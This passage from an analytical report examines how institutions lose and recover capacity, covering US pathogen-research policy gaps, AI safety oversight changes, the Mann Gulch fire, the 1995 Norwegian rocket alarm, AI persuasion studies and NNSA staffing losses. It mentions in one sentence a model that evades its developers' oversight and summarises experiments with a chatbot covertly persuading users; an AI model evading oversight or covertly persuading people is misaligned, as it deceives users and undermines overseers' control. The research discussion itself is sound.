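Universities meanwhile had to decide which rules to follow. The University of Michigan's *New Federal Policy on Research with Pathogens and Biological Toxins* (2025) told researchers to keep meeting the expectations of the 2024 policy. Temple University (2025) treated the 2024 policy's introduction as paused and told staff that its own committees would review research in the interim. Harvard Medical School told its researchers that the order superseded the policy and that a replacement would come by September 2025. That July, the Congressional Research Service (2025) was still unsure whether the older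 policies applied to research that the 2024 policy would have covered.

Despite that uncertainty, the select agent rules and NIH's guidelines on genetic engineering remained in force, and researchers had to stop the federally funded work that the government considered most dangerous. The uncertainty was about other research whose results someone could misuse. NIH told GAO that it had supported roughly 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving agents on the older policies' list, though many would not have involved worrying experiments. In January 2026, GAO described those policies as if they still applied, so reviewers may have carried on as before.

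### The replacement and its own delays

The new policy, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July 2026, 441 days after the order that set a 120-day deadline for it. It bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. Projects that might fall into that category need a recommendation from a new independent review body, which would check that they do not. The ban does not cover privately funded research, and a working group will consider how to handle that research.

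The new policy did not immediately end the suspensions. Federal agencies had 90 days, until 18 October, to set up the review body. One part of the policy gives them 120 days to issue guidance, until 17 November, but another gives them 180 days, until January 2027. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses the 120-day deadline and keeps flagged projects on hold until NIH has set its own requirements.

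The policy replaces a fixed list of agents with researchers' own judgment of whether their work could have significant harmful consequences. This broad test can cover organisms nobody thought to list, but it leaves more room for disagreement. Even some scientists who wanted tighter control feared the vague wording would confuse people about which studies the government would support, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, ASM's chief strategy officer said the country should pay for safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful research.

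The policy also relies heavily on honesty. A researcher who finds that her experiment may count as dangerous must stop at once and tell her funder within 24 hours. If she fails to recognise or report the danger, she can lose up to five years of federal funding. If she would lose one year of work by reporting and five by being caught, it is in her interest to report only when the chance of being caught exceeds one in five. The review body may audit up to a quarter of the declarations that a project is not dangerous, but audits can miss things. It therefore still matters that researchers feel obliged to report, and those who think the ban is misguided may feel less obliged.

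### The AI Safety Institute and the 2026 accord

Federal priorities on AI changed in 2025 and then partly changed back. The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, in November 2023. Its staff tested advanced models and wrote guidance, but could not require a test or block a release. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to major models before and after release.

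On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump revoked the Biden order that required developers of the most powerful models to report safety test results to the government, and he did not replace the requirement. The following month, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. On 3 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He said that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and he narrowed the centre's focus to demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. He also asked it to assess foreign AI systems and resist burdensome foreign regulation.

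The centre's work changed less than its new name suggests. It continued voluntary testing with American companies, and in September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Its new priorities could even strengthen control of the most catastrophic misuse if staff spend more time on weapons. A programme built around risks that officials can already demonstrate is less suited to other dangers, such as a model that evades its developers' oversight.

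On 29 September 2026, Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies may have to choose auditors before knowing exactly what the auditors will check.

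Safety was back on the agenda 20 months after Trump revoked the reporting duty. The accord may lead to more outside scrutiny than the old institute could demand, but it is voluntary, and another change of priorities could end it as quickly as the earlier change ended mandatory reporting.

### Should regulators follow public values?

One objection to treating these shifts as a danger is that public institutions should follow public values. Jay Bhattacharya, the director of NIH, took this view when Trump signed the pathogen order, saying it allowed the public to "say 'no, don't take this risk.'" He has a good case, because virologists know more than other people about what an experiment might reveal but have no special authority to decide whether that knowledge is worth a small chance of a pandemic. They also depend on the grants that fund this research. A regulator that ignored the public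 on such matters would be hard to defend and might lose the cooperation it needs.

Officials can still misjudge what the public wants. A cascade might reveal a view that most people had long held in private, or it might frighten a majority into silence and make a minority view look universal. Elections, legislative votes and public comment periods increase a regulator's lag, but they also give officials time to find out which has happened.

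A government can also adopt a new goal without leaving people unsure which rules apply. NIH is replacing its nearly 50-year-old guidelines on genetic engineering with a policy that covers all biohazards. It held six regional listening sessions and published a draft. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) invited responses until 19 October 2026. The existing guidelines stay in force until the new policy is final, so laboratories will know whom to tell about an accident throughout the change. They must currently report significant accidents within 30 days, and some exposures immediately, according to NIH (2026).

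If a gap in oversight opens, the danger depends on what people are allowed to do during it. Researchers had to stop the experiments covered by the 2025 suspension, which delayed useful work but did not let it continue unsupervised. When Trump revoked the AI reporting duty, developers could keep training and releasing models without sending the government the test results.

A hypothetical example shows how much risk a gap of the more permissive kind can add. Suppose the yearly chance of a serious accident is 1 percent under an old rule, 2 percent with no rule, and 0.5 percent under a better rule. A gap of 441 days with no rule would add about 1.2 percentage points of risk. The better rule would reduce risk by half a point a year compared with the old one, so it would take about two years and five months to offset the gap. Keeping the old rule until the new one is ready avoids the added risk.

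The White House could have let the 2024 pathogen policy take effect and also suspended the most dangerous experiments. But universities might then have had to change their procedures twice, which seemed wasteful when officials expected a replacement policy within four months.

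## Loss of a shared understanding of events

A regulator can keep its powers, budget and public support and still fail because its staff cannot work out together what is happening. *Sense-making* is the process by which a group forms a shared understanding of events and how to respond to them. Safety rules depend on it because people have to recognise a situation before they can apply the rule that covers it.

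### From a signal to a response

Suppose two technicians in a pathogen laboratory develop a fever in the same week. Someone has to notice that both handled the same samples. The safety officer has to accept that they may have caught something at work rather than flu. Then people have to know who closes the room, who arranges the medical tests and who calls the government.

If each of these three steps works 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, the whole response works about 86 percent of the time. If a reorganisation leaves people unsure who is allowed to close the room, and the last step then works only half the time, the figure drops to about 45 percent, even if the technicians are as alert as before.

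Disruption can damage any of the steps. New staff may not know what a normal week looks like, and so not realize that two fevers are unusual. If laboratory accidents have become a partisan issue, the safety officer may suspect the motives of whoever reports a concern. After a change of leadership, two managers may each think the other is in charge.

Groups can also mistake a harmless event for a hazard. People trained to accept alarms more readily miss fewer hazards but also believe more false alarms, which can be just as dangerous when the response is a nuclear launch.

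### The Mann Gulch fire

The best-known study of a group losing its shared understanding of events is Karl Weick's *The Collapse of Sensemaking in Organizations* (1993). It reinterprets a forest-fire disaster that Norman Maclean had reconstructed in his book *Young Men and Fire*.

On 5 August 1949, 15 smokejumpers (firefighters who parachute into remote country) landed near a small fire in Mann Gulch, Montana, and joined a ranger who had been fighting it alone. The spotters on their plane expected it to be what the crew called a "10:00 fire", one that would be under control by ten the next morning. The crew's radio smashed on landing because its parachute failed to open.

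The foreman, Wagner Dodge, thought the thick forest near the landing site might be a death trap. He told his second in command, William Hellman, to lead the crew down the other side of the gulch towards the river. Soon after rejoining them at about 5:40 p.m., Dodge saw that the fire had crossed the gulch and blocked their way. He turned the crew around and led them uphill through tall, dry grass. As the flames gained on them, he told the men to drop their tools. Then he set fire to the grass in front of them and ordered them to lie down in the burnt patch, where the main fire would have nothing to burn. None of them obeyed. Dodge survived in the ashes, and Robert Sallee and Walter Rumsey escaped through a crevice near the top of the ridge. The other 13 men died.

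Weick argues that the crew explained away signs of danger because they expected an easy fire. Dodge had stopped to eat and one of the men was taking photographs, which suggested that the fire was less serious than it looked. The crew's roles were also breaking down. Hellman normally walked at the back and repeated the foreman's orders to check that everyone understood them. With Hellman in front, nobody did that job, and he had little practice at choosing escape routes. The order to drop their tools then made the men wonder whether they were still a fire crew. By the time Dodge lit his fire, they no longer saw him as a leader whose strange order might make sense.

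In this account, confusion weakened the roles, and weaker roles made the confusion worse. Some simple arithmetic shows why such a loop is dangerous. Suppose that each unit of lost role structure costs the group *a* units of shared understanding, and each unit of lost understanding costs *b* units of structure. An initial loss of one unit of structure leads to a further loss of *ab*, then (*ab*)², and so on. If *ab* is less than 1, the total loss is

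1/(1 − *ab*).

If *a* and *b* are both 0.8, the group loses a total of about 2.8 units of structure. If *ab* is 1 or more, the losses continue until no structure remains. But people can respond to confusion by checking who is in charge and asking one another what they see. They then restore structure when they are confused, so the sign of *b* changes and the total loss is 1/(1 + *ab*), or about 0.6 units in the first example.

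*The Collapse of Sensemaking in Organizations* suggests four things that could have helped. A crew used to improvising might have seen the point of Dodge's fire. If each man had been able to picture every role, someone could have taken over the roles Dodge and Hellman left empty. Wisdom, which Weick describes as an attitude that avoids both overconfidence and excessive caution, would have kept the men curious about a fire that did not behave as expected. Finally, people need to report honestly what they see, take one another's reports seriously and trust their own observations. In the Tenerife air disaster, a co-pilot strongly suspected another plane was on the runway, but he said nothing when his captain began to take off without clearance.

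Weick also thought that many systems of roles may change too slowly for a fast-changing environment, and that only groups talking face to face can keep up. This is adaptation lag on a scale of minutes. Face-to-face talk suits a control room or an emergency team better than a national regulator, whose staff work in many places and mostly communicate in writing.

### Doubts about the story

Weick's study is an interpretation of one disaster, and parts of it are disputed. A blog post, *Error and Blame, part 1* (2015), compares it with Maclean's book, which was Weick's only source on the fire. According to Maclean, smokejumpers at the time used "ten o'clock fire" for every fire they jumped on, so the phrase was not a judgment about this one. The post also argues that after an hour in the gulch the men had given up hope of finishing by morning, and that the terrain hid the fire from them when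 it turned deadly.

Rothermel (1993), in *Mann Gulch Fire*, estimated that in the final stretch of grass the fire advanced at roughly 180 to 230 metres a minute, while the slowest men ran at about 120. He subtitled the paper "A Race That Couldn't Be Won". Sallee and Rumsey both said that the crew had not been worried about safety shortly before turning back, which supports Weick's view that the men misjudged the fire. But they could have misjudged it because of what they could see, without clinging to any belief.

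The men's refusal to join Dodge is better evidence for Weick, because the official inquiry concluded that they would have lived if they had obeyed. But they had only seconds to grasp an unfamiliar tactic, and no one can confirm what those who died were thinking.

Rothermel contrasts the disaster with a fire in Idaho in 1985, when flames trapped 73 firefighters for an hour or two. They were badly frightened, but they stayed together, followed orders and lay under reflective shelters in clearings that crews had prepared. All survived, and only five needed hospital treatment. Training and working radios probably helped them act together, although investigators gave much of the credit to the shelters and clearings. A regulator can prepare similarly by deciding in advance what everyone should do when nobody understands the situation, such as stopping work and sealing the room.

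*The collapse of sensemaking at Yarnell Hill* (Parrish, Clark and Holloway, 2020) uses Weick's ideas to study an Arizona fire that killed 19 firefighters in 2013. But Yarnell Hill and the fire Weick studied are a narrow basis for conclusions about agencies with thousands of staff.

### A research rocket over Norway

In 1995 a missing letter led Russian officers to mistake a scientific rocket for a possible nuclear attack. David Hoffman described the incident in a *Washington Post* article reprinted in the Congressional Record's *NATO Expansion* (1998).

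On 21 December 1994, Norway's foreign ministry wrote to Russia and other neighbours that a rocket built to study the northern lights would take off between 15 January and 10 February, depending on the weather. Earlier notices had reached Russia's radar crews, but this one never did.

Norwegian and American scientists launched the rocket, a four-stage Black Brant XII, at dawn on 25 January. Norway had launched 607 scientific rockets since 1962, all smaller. This one climbed almost vertically and reached an altitude of 1,453 kilometres, according to EUCOM, the American military command for Europe. It looked to Russian radar operators like a missile from an American Trident submarine. Such a missile could have hit Russia's submarine bases on the Kola Peninsula within five or six minutes, or exploded at high altitude to disable Russia's command system before a larger attack.

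Nikolai Devyanin, the chief designer of Russia's nuclear briefcases, told Hoffman that the operators were under crushing pressure. Their superiors might reprimand them for a false alarm, but the operators also remembered 1987, when a young German, Mathias Rust, flew a small plane through Soviet air defences and landed in Red Square. They reported an unidentified missile with an unknown destination. The general on duty passed the alert on because he did not want the blame for a disaster.

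According to Devyanin, the command network then switched into combat mode and set off an alarm on the three briefcases that President Boris Yeltsin, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff kept with them. Yeltsin telephoned the other two, and they followed the rocket on their screens. The briefcases can send permission to fire, but the General Staff controls the launch itself. To retaliate before a missile landed, Yeltsin would have had to decide within about eight minutes. Within minutes the military concluded that the rocket was no threat, and it fell into the sea.

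Unlike the men at Mann Gulch, everyone in this chain seems to have known their role, but they did not have information that Norway had given their government five weeks earlier.

It is unclear whether the upheaval after the Soviet collapse caused the letter announcing the launch to go missing. Hoffman wrote that it got lost in the Russian bureaucracy, but the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says only that it failed to arrive "for unknown reasons". Stable governments also lose letters, and one lost notice in more than 30 years of launches could be bad luck. But the collapse did make such mistakes harder to correct. By 1998 only about half of the original Soviet warning radars stood on Russian soil, and Russia's satellites could not fully watch the oceans where American submarines patrolled.

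### How dangerous was it?

Peter Pry, a former CIA official, called the incident "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age", but Vladimir Dvorkin, who directed a Russian military research institute, saw no danger in it, "none at all". Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn’t Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) collects many such accounts.

Accounts differ on how far the alarm went. Yeltsin announced the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat, wrote that the warning reached the briefcase but reportedly not the crews at the missile bases. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, told Russia Matters that it probably never reached Yeltsin, and he finds it plausible that officials staged a scene with the briefcase the following day. They had motives to do so, since the war in Chechnya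 was going badly and the officers who ran the warning system wanted to avoid a takeover by another branch of the military. But in an earlier PONARS Eurasia memo, *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch*, Podvig had written that the alarm seemed to have gone all the way to the top. Russia has never officially disclosed the details.

The accounts also differ on what Russia would have done if the confusion had lasted. Hoffman described a doctrine of launching before enemy warheads arrive. Podvig says that the standard procedure is to wait for nuclear explosions on Russian territory, and that the system is not designed to respond to a single missile. He rates the incident about 3 out of 10 for danger. Experts also disagree about who could have ordered a launch. Sokolski and Tertrais (2013), in *Nuclear Weapons Security Crises*, report claims that all three holders of the briefcases must agree,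 but most informed sources say that any one of them is enough. If each had a 1 percent chance of wrongly approving a launch, independently of the others, the risk would be about 3 percent if any one could order it and one in a million if all three had to agree. In practice all three would be looking at the same misleading data, so requiring agreement would reduce the risk much less than this calculation suggests.

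Defenders of the system point out that it stopped the alarm in time. Alexander Pikayev, whom Frontline's *Alexander Pikayev* describes as a member of the Russian parliament, said that it "demonstrated its efficiency". Podvig's low rating seems closer to the truth than Pry's superlative, since a nuclear war is unlikely to start with a lone missile and nobody has shown that Russia came close to launching. But the outcome also depended on political conditions. Common Dreams' *How a Nuclear Near-Miss in '95 Would Be a Disaster Today* (2015) notes that tension between Russia and the West was very low at the time.

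How seriously an officer should take a suspicious radar track depends on how likely he thought an attack was before he saw it. Suppose such a track is 1,000 times more likely to appear during an attack than otherwise. The officer should then multiply the odds he already gave to an attack by 1,000. On a calm day, when he puts those odds at 1 to 1,000,000, the track raises them to only 1 to 1,000. In a crisis, when he starts from 1 to 1,000, the same track makes an attack as likely as not.

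If the officer knows that a research rocket is due that day, the track is no longer surprising, and *L* falls close to 1. Norway's letter covered 27 possible days, so it would have lowered *L* less, but still substantially. A lost letter is therefore most dangerous in a crisis. According to Chatham House, distrust between the two sides was near its peak in 1983, when a Soviet satellite system mistakenly reported an American attack.

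More time would also help, since someone might find the letter. *Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert* (Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel, 1997) used the incident to argue that countries should stop keeping missiles constantly ready to fire.

### Epistemic security

Whole societies also have to make sense of emergencies. *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies* (Seger, Avin and colleagues, 2020) uses the term *epistemic security* for a society's ability to protect the processes by which people produce, share and use reliable information. A society with more of it is better able to form accurate shared beliefs in a crisis and act on them in time.

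Seger and colleagues ran workshops on invented but plausible crises to find out where those processes might fail. They were concerned that publishers sacrifice accuracy for attention, that close-knit communities reject information that challenges their views, and that new technology makes it harder to tell whether a source is trustworthy. Such exercises can reveal weaknesses but can't show how common or serious they are. International Security Journal's *Exploring epistemic security* adds that modern technology has made good information easier to produce and spread than ever.

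In 2021, Loomba and colleagues showed false claims about Covid-19 vaccines to people in Britain and the United States. Among those who had said they would definitely accept a vaccine, willingness fell by about 6 percentage points in each country. Allen, Watts and Rand (2024) estimated that vaccine-sceptical Facebook posts that fact-checkers had not flagged reduced intentions to get vaccinated 46 times as much as posts flagged as false, mainly because far more people saw them. Many of the unflagged posts, such as a news story about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after vaccination, were accurate but misleading, so removing falsehoods would have prevented only a small part of the harm.

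Both studies concern individual intentions. GFMD's *Epistemic security* distinguishes the quality of information from the stability of the system through which a society comes to know things. There is still no accepted measure of that stability. People can also understand a danger without cooperating, as happened during the Ebola epidemic among residents of Monrovia who distrusted their government.

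### AI, persuasion and agreement

AI could weaken shared understanding by persuading many people to believe different things. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

Covert influence looks much weaker than open persuasion. In an experiment, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (November 2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot. For eight weeks, whenever a certain economic policy came up, the chatbot argued against the user's view without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. This moved opinion by the equivalent of about 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points.

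The result is reassuring about chatbots that introduce bias into everyday conversation, but less so about emergencies, when many people may ask a chatbot directly what is happening and have no settled opinion about it.

But persuasion does not always divide people. If AI moved everyone 21 points in the same direction, they would disagree no more than before, but if it moved two halves of the public that far in opposite directions, the gap between them could grow by 42 points. The effect on shared understanding depends on whether people hear the same arguments and whether those arguments are true. In a 2024 study by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, conversations with an AI model that presented counter-evidence reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20 percent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

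AI can also help groups agree. Tessler and colleagues (2024) tested a system called the Habermas Machine on small groups in Britain discussing divisive issues such as immigration. Participants wrote down their opinions, and the system drafted statements that it predicted the whole group would support, then revised them in response to criticism. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. The human mediators were fellow participants, so professionals might have done better. Groups can also agree on something false. The crew at Mann Gulch, for example, seems to have agreed for a while that its fire was not dangerous.

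These AI studies tested the opinions of members of the public, not the decisions of regulators. An inspector or a radar officer has instruments, training and a set procedure, but may have only minutes to decide. Professionals might be harder to mislead because they can check a claim against their own data, but one officer's mistake can matter more than the mistakes of thousands of voters. A more relevant experiment would give teams of inspectors an ambiguous accident report and conflicting AI-written accounts of the accident, then record how long they took to agree and how often they were right.

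## How weakened institutions lose the ability to recover

The people who run a regulator also have to repair it. If a shock removes some of its inspectors, lawyers and engineers, the regulator does its ordinary work less well and has fewer people to notice outdated rules, rewrite them and train new staff. It then falls further behind, which weakens it even more. The basic model of adaptation lag leaves out this loop because its adaptation rate, *a*, stays the same however unhealthy the institution becomes.

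### Three capacities

*Disempowerment spirals as a likely mechanism for existential catastrophe* describes a feedback loop in which a threat reduces someone's capacity to respond to it. One of its examples is a city falling under the control of organised crime. A gang intimidates witnesses and corrupts the police, and each success makes the next one easier.

The essay divides the capacity to respond into reasoning (noticing a problem and working out what would help), implementation (doing it) and coordination (acting together as a group). A pathogen regulator needs analysts who can spot an unusual run of accidents, inspectors who can visit the laboratories, and working relations with the police and health departments. Losing one capacity can waste the others. Without analysts, for instance, the inspectors may visit the wrong laboratories.

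In most of the essay's examples, the damage also makes the victim worse at handling unrelated threats. HIV kills mainly by leaving people unable to fight other infections. Similarly, a regulator that lost its experts in a budget dispute might mishandle a new technology that had nothing to do with the dispute. The essay suggests that the point of no return usually comes well before the collapse, and that people can rarely tell when they have passed it.

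These examples show that spirals happen but not how often. The essay concedes that it has no "tight argument" that most existential risks would involve one. Most infections do not behave like HIV, and many leave the immune system better prepared for the same germ. The danger of a spiral depends on how much more slowly an institution adapts when its health declines.

### Adding the loop to the model

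A diagram by Vasconcelos and colleagues includes a possible link from an institution's health to its adaptation, but they leave the link out of their equations. The version below is this report's own extension. It assumes that the adaptation rate is proportional to health:

*a* = *a*₀*x*,

where *a*₀ is the rate at full health. If conditions change at a rate *r*, the steady lag of *r*/*a* becomes *r*/(*a*₀*x*). Health is steady when *x*² equals 1 minus the square of the lag. Combining the two conditions and multiplying by *x*² gives

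*x*⁴ − *x*² + (*r*/*a*₀)² = 0.

This is a quadratic equation in *x*², with solutions

*x*² = ½ ± ½√(1 − 4(*r*/*a*₀)²).

The square root exists only if *r* is at most *a*₀/2, so the loop halves the fastest sustained change that the institution can survive. In the basic model, steady health sinks towards zero as the pace of change approaches the limit. With the loop, it is still about 0.71 at the limit, so an institution that seems to be doing a tolerable job could be close to collapse.

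With *a*₀ = 0.2 a year, the institution survives change at *r* = 0.08, and its health settles at 0.89. At *r* = 0.12, it has no steady state and eventually collapses, although its health would be 0.8 in the basic model.

The collapse takes a long time to become obvious. If the institution starts in full health with no lag and *r* is 0.12, its health after ten years is 0.84 with the loop and 0.86 in the basic model. After twenty years the figures are 0.66 and 0.81. With the loop, health reaches zero soon after the thirtieth year.

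Even at a pace of change that an institution can normally survive, a large enough shock can push it into continuing decline. At *r* = 0.08, the equation has another solution with a health of 0.45 and a lag of 0.89. An institution that is slightly healthier and less out of date than this will recover, while one that is slightly worse on both counts will keep declining. If outside conditions stopped changing, the declining institution would recover from any positive level of health as long as its lag was below 1, so a pause in the disruption can save it.

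### Institutions that depend on one another

Vasconcelos and colleagues do include a similar loop in a second model, in which many institutions face the same changing conditions and help one another adapt. For example, one agency might train another's inspectors or share its test results. An institution's adaptation rate is the sum of its neighbours' contributions, divided by the average number of links per institution. A neighbour at full health contributes the most, one at zero health contributes half as much, and one that has passed the point of no return at −1 contributes nothing.

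Suppose a national agency is linked to four small local agencies that have no other links, and the average adaptation rate at full health is 0.2 a year. The five agencies have an average of 1.6 links each. Each local agency has one link, so it adapts at 0.125 a year, while the national agency has four and adapts at 0.5. If conditions change at 0.14 a year, the local agencies cannot keep up. The national agency could keep up with change more than three times as fast as this, but only while the local agencies are healthy. Once they have all collapsed, its adaptation rate is zero and it collapses too.

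In the simulations by Vasconcelos and colleagues, poorly connected units also failed first, and well-connected ones failed later because they had lost their sources of help. Networks of 1,000 units with an average adaptation rate of 1 collapsed at around *r* = 0.475, whereas a single unit in the basic model survives any *r* below 1. If every unit had the same number of links, the limit calculated from the equations would be about 0.65, so part of the fragility comes from the uneven connections. A unit with half the average number of links adapts at half the average rate even when all its neighbours are healthy.

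If real regulators behave this way, someone who watches only the large national agencies will notice the trouble late. But Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that links can also spread shocks, in which case the best-connected institutions might fail sooner. A large agency may also depend much less on small ones than they depend on it.

### Dismissals at the nuclear weapons agency

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the US Energy Department, maintains the country's nuclear weapons. Contractors do most of the physical work under federal supervision. In May 2024, the Government Accountability Office reported that about 1,800 federal staff oversaw more than 55,000 contractor employees, and that NNSA already had trouble recruiting and keeping people.

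On Thursday 13 February 2025, as part of the Trump administration's drive to shrink the government, the agency abruptly dismissed many of its probationary employees, most of whom were new to federal service or recently promoted. Three officials quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *Trump administration tries to bring back fired nuclear weapons workers* (2025) said that up to 350 people had lost their jobs. About 30 percent of the cuts were at the Pantex plant in Texas, which reassembles warheads. Some employees found out on Friday morning when they could not get into their offices. By late that night, the agency's acting head had reversed all but 28 dismissals, but managers could not reach everyone, and some employees were unsure whether to return.

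The official figures are lower. In a letter to Senator Edward Markey a week later, NNSA (2025) said it had issued 177 dismissal notices and withdrawn 150, and that those 150 employees had returned to work. The letter lists the jobs of the 27 people whose dismissals stood but does not explain why the officials gave a higher total.

NNSA had judged each job by its immediate effect on national security and public safety, a test that can overlook jobs an agency needs in order to recover. Ten of the 27 people were programme analysts and only two were engineers. The others included two human resources specialists and a learning manager. Losing them would not immediately make warheads less secure, but an agency short of staff needs such people to recruit and train replacements.

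The 27 dismissals removed little more than 1 percent of NNSA's federal staff. Many more people left voluntarily. By 20 February, 153 employees had asked to join a government programme that paid people to resign. The agency had exempted 503 positions, including those of the agents who transport nuclear weapons. For any other position, it could refuse a request only by exempting the whole job category.

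According to GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration*, published in October 2026, NNSA's federal workforce peaked at 1,991 in late 2024 and had fallen by 236, or 11.9 percent, by March 2026. Most of those who left had retired or resigned, and the agency hired very few people during 2025. It now has about 70,000 contractor employees, or roughly 40 for each federal employee, compared with about 31 in 2024. NNSA also stopped its workforce planning in response to presidential directives, and so lost some of its ability to identify which departures mattered most.

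The agency called the reductions "manageable". In USA Today's *Understaffed nuke agency hit by DOGE and safety worries*, Marvin Adams, a former deputy administrator, said he feared delays in delivering warheads to the military. *Oversight of nuclear material security cut back due to civil service reductions* (Newhouse, 2026) reported GAO's finding that the losses had also affected security. One field office lost 40 percent of its nuclear security oversight staff, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The National Security Exemption Was Good for Thirty-Five Hires* (2026). Documents collected by the Los Alamos Study Group show that government safety inspectors raised concerns about federal staffing at Los Alamos, where production of plutonium cores for warheads is expanding. These reports suggest that oversight has weakened, which makes an accident or theft more likely, but they do not show that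 either has happened.

They also do not show that departures led to more departures. NPR's *Trump firings cause chaos at agency responsible for America's nuclear weapons* (2025) quotes an employee asking "why would anybody want to take these jobs?", and the dismissals may well have driven others away. But for the 27 dismissals to have caused all 256 departures counted by Bureaucracy Times, each departure would have had to prompt about 0.9 more on average. The paid resignation offer is a simpler explanation for many of them.

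### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

An agency can fill a vacant post without replacing what the previous holder knew. Fialka reports in *Los Alamos Lab Tries to Stem the Decline of Bomb Know-How* that when the weapons designer John Richter retired from Los Alamos, he had worked on 42 warheads, nearly as many as the 45 China had ever built and tested.

The Energy Department's office for cleaning up nuclear sites faces a similar loss. GAO found that 409 people left the office in the 2025 fiscal year, including 180 in jobs critical to its mission, and that the office planned to hire about 174 in 2026. More than a third of the remaining staff will be eligible to retire by 2030. Weapons Complex Monitor reported that experience at the Hanford site in Washington state suggests new recruits struggle to replace the knowledge that older staff take with them. At the nuclear waste repository near Carlsbad,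 New Mexico, all four facility oversight jobs were vacant, according to NOTUS. GAO called such jobs "chronically understaffed" at many sites, so the recent departures are probably not the only cause of the vacancies.

Fogbank, a classified material used in the W76 submarine warhead, shows how hard it can be to recover lost knowledge. In the 2000s, while refurbishing these warheads, NNSA found that it no longer knew how to make the material. It had kept few records of production in the 1980s, and almost everyone with the expertise had retired or left. GAO reported in 2009 that problems with the refurbishment had caused a one-year delay and nearly $70 million in extra costs.

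Engineers rebuilt the production process, but the new material did not match the old. They eventually discovered that the original process had depended on an impurity in one of the ingredients, and that modern cleaning removed this impurity. The original workers had not known that it mattered, so better records might have saved time but could not have included this explanation.

However, the engineers did recover the process. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* notes that people had cited the loss of Fogbank as a reason to design new warheads instead of refurbishing old ones. It argues that the government only needed to put some emphasis on restarting production. People who want a replacement have a motive to exaggerate how permanent a loss is. Still, the government had time to relearn the process because it already had working warheads. A regulator that lost the ability to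 contain an outbreak would have much less time.

### Accumulating damage from AI

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Atoosa Kasirzadeh applies similar reasoning to whole societies. In the usual account, which Kasirzadeh calls *decisive* risk, an AI system far more capable than people causes a sudden catastrophe. In the *accumulative* account, many less capable systems each do limited harm to different parts of society, and these harms spread and reinforce one another. As society becomes less able to correct itself, each new disruption is more likely to add to existing problems than to fade.

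The paper illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. AI has made propaganda more persuasive, household devices easier to hack and surveillance more intrusive, and has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. A cyberattack that a healthier society might have survived then cuts off power across three continents. Already unstable markets collapse, people do not trust the information they receive, and governments are too busy with their own crises to work together. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

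In both the feedback model and Kasirzadeh's account, the effect of a shock depends on how much damage came before it. But the model follows one institution and one kind of change, while Kasirzadeh's account includes many sources of harm and has no equations. That account also allows for temporary recoveries during a long decline, so a successful repair does not refute it. This makes it more realistic but harder to test.

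One objection to Kasirzadeh's argument is that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more closely connected, as the rapid spread of Covid-19 and its economic effects showed. But those connections also aided recovery from the pandemic by helping researchers share data and develop vaccines quickly. Another objection is that accumulating harms are too complex to predict. Kasirzadeh calls this complexity an advantage because recognising it can lead to better monitoring, but does not say which warning signs would reveal an approaching threshold.

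The paper recommends a network of bodies, each of which would monitor one sector and share its findings, alongside central oversight of the most advanced AI. Those bodies would also need protection from the damage they are monitoring. If they depended on one another for data and expertise, the least connected might fail first, as happens in the network model.

### When damage brings help

Damage often prompts repair, which is the most obvious objection to the spiral. NNSA reversed most of its dismissals within about a day, and engineers relearned how to make Fogbank. The Federation of American Scientists' *Ongoing DOE Staff Shortages Limit Trump Energy Priorities* (2026) says that the Energy Department's activity began to rebound in 2026, but that the department could still fall short without more targeted hiring. Help can also come from abroad, as it did for nuclear institutions after the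 Soviet collapse.

The model can include such help. Suppose that outsiders replace a share *m* of the adaptive capacity that an institution loses, so that

*a* = *a*₀[*x* + *m*(1 − *x*)].

If *m* is zero, the institution gets no help and the fastest survivable change is half of *a*₀, as before. If outsiders replace half of what it loses, the limit rises to about 0.65*a*₀. If they replace all of it, the loop disappears and the limit is *a*₀, as in the basic model. If *m* is 2, outsiders supply twice what the institution loses and the limit is 2*a*₀. People who expect spirals and people who expect repair therefore disagree largely about the size of *m*.

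How much help an institution gets probably depends on how visible the damage is. The February dismissals locked people out of their offices and were in the news within a day. A year of retirements attracts less attention, even if it removes more expertise. Help can also arrive too late, which the equation does not account for. The institution's own analysts may be best placed to say what help it needs, so losing them could also reduce *m*.

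### Telling a spiral from a setback

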